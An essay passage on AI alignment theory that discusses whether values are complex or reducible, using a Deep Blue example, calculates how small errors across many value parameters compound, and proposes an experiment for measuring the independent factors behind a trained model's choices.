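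The answer also depends on whether the optimizer values the details of its goal for their own sake or only as means to a simpler end. A dispute in *What is human morals and metamorals?* illustrates this with Deep Blue, a chess computer that judged positions with a function of some 8,000 parts. One reader argued that engineers could discard all the parts and rebuild what matters from the single aim of winning, and that human values are likewise means to a simpler end. Another replied that if Deep Blue valued the parts for their own sake, losing them would be a disaster for it even if it still won. This second reader held that people value friendship and discovery for their own sake, and that no shorter description can replace them.

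If a good outcome depends on very many parameters, trying to get them all right by measuring them one by one will almost certainly fail. If each has a 99 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all are right is 98 per cent for two parameters, 37 per cent for 100 and about 0.004 per cent for 1,000. Forecasters could then predict little about a strong optimizer's final outcome beyond what holds for most goals. Safety would have to come from limits on optimization, or from people who can still correct the system as errors appear.

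In that calculation, any single error is fatal, which is true only if the ingredients of a good outcome multiply. If 100 equally important ingredients add instead, losing one leaves 99 per cent of the value. Many small errors can also partly cancel, as they do in a majority vote. The number of parameters therefore matters less than how they combine, and nobody has measured either for a trained AI system. A first step would be to train many copies of a model that pass the same tests, give them difficult trade-offs that were not in the tests, and count how many independent factors explain the differences in their choices.
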